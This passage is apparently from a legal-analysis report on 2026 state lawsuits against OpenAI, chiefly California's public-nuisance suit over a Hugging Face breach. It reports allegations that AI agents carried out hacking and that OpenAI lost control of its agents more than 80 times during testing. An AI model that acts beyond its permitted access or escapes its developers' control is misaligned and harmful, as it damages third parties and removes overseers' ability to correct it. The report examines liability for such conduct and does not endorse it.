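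In October, at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Most of the allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, but the states also allege that the danger from rogue agents was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing.

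California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is directly about the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, and it wants the court to order changes and take any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because the state is not claiming compensation for Hugging Face, the economic-loss rule should not bar its claims. AB 316 would also make it hard for OpenAI to plead that the agents acted on their own.

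OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a weak defence because an entire industry can be careless, but it may influence what a judge orders. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

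As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on liability for any of the three incidents, and no party has announced a settlement. California's case may be the first to produce the internal records from May and June that would show whether OpenAI's managers understood the warnings before they restarted the tests.
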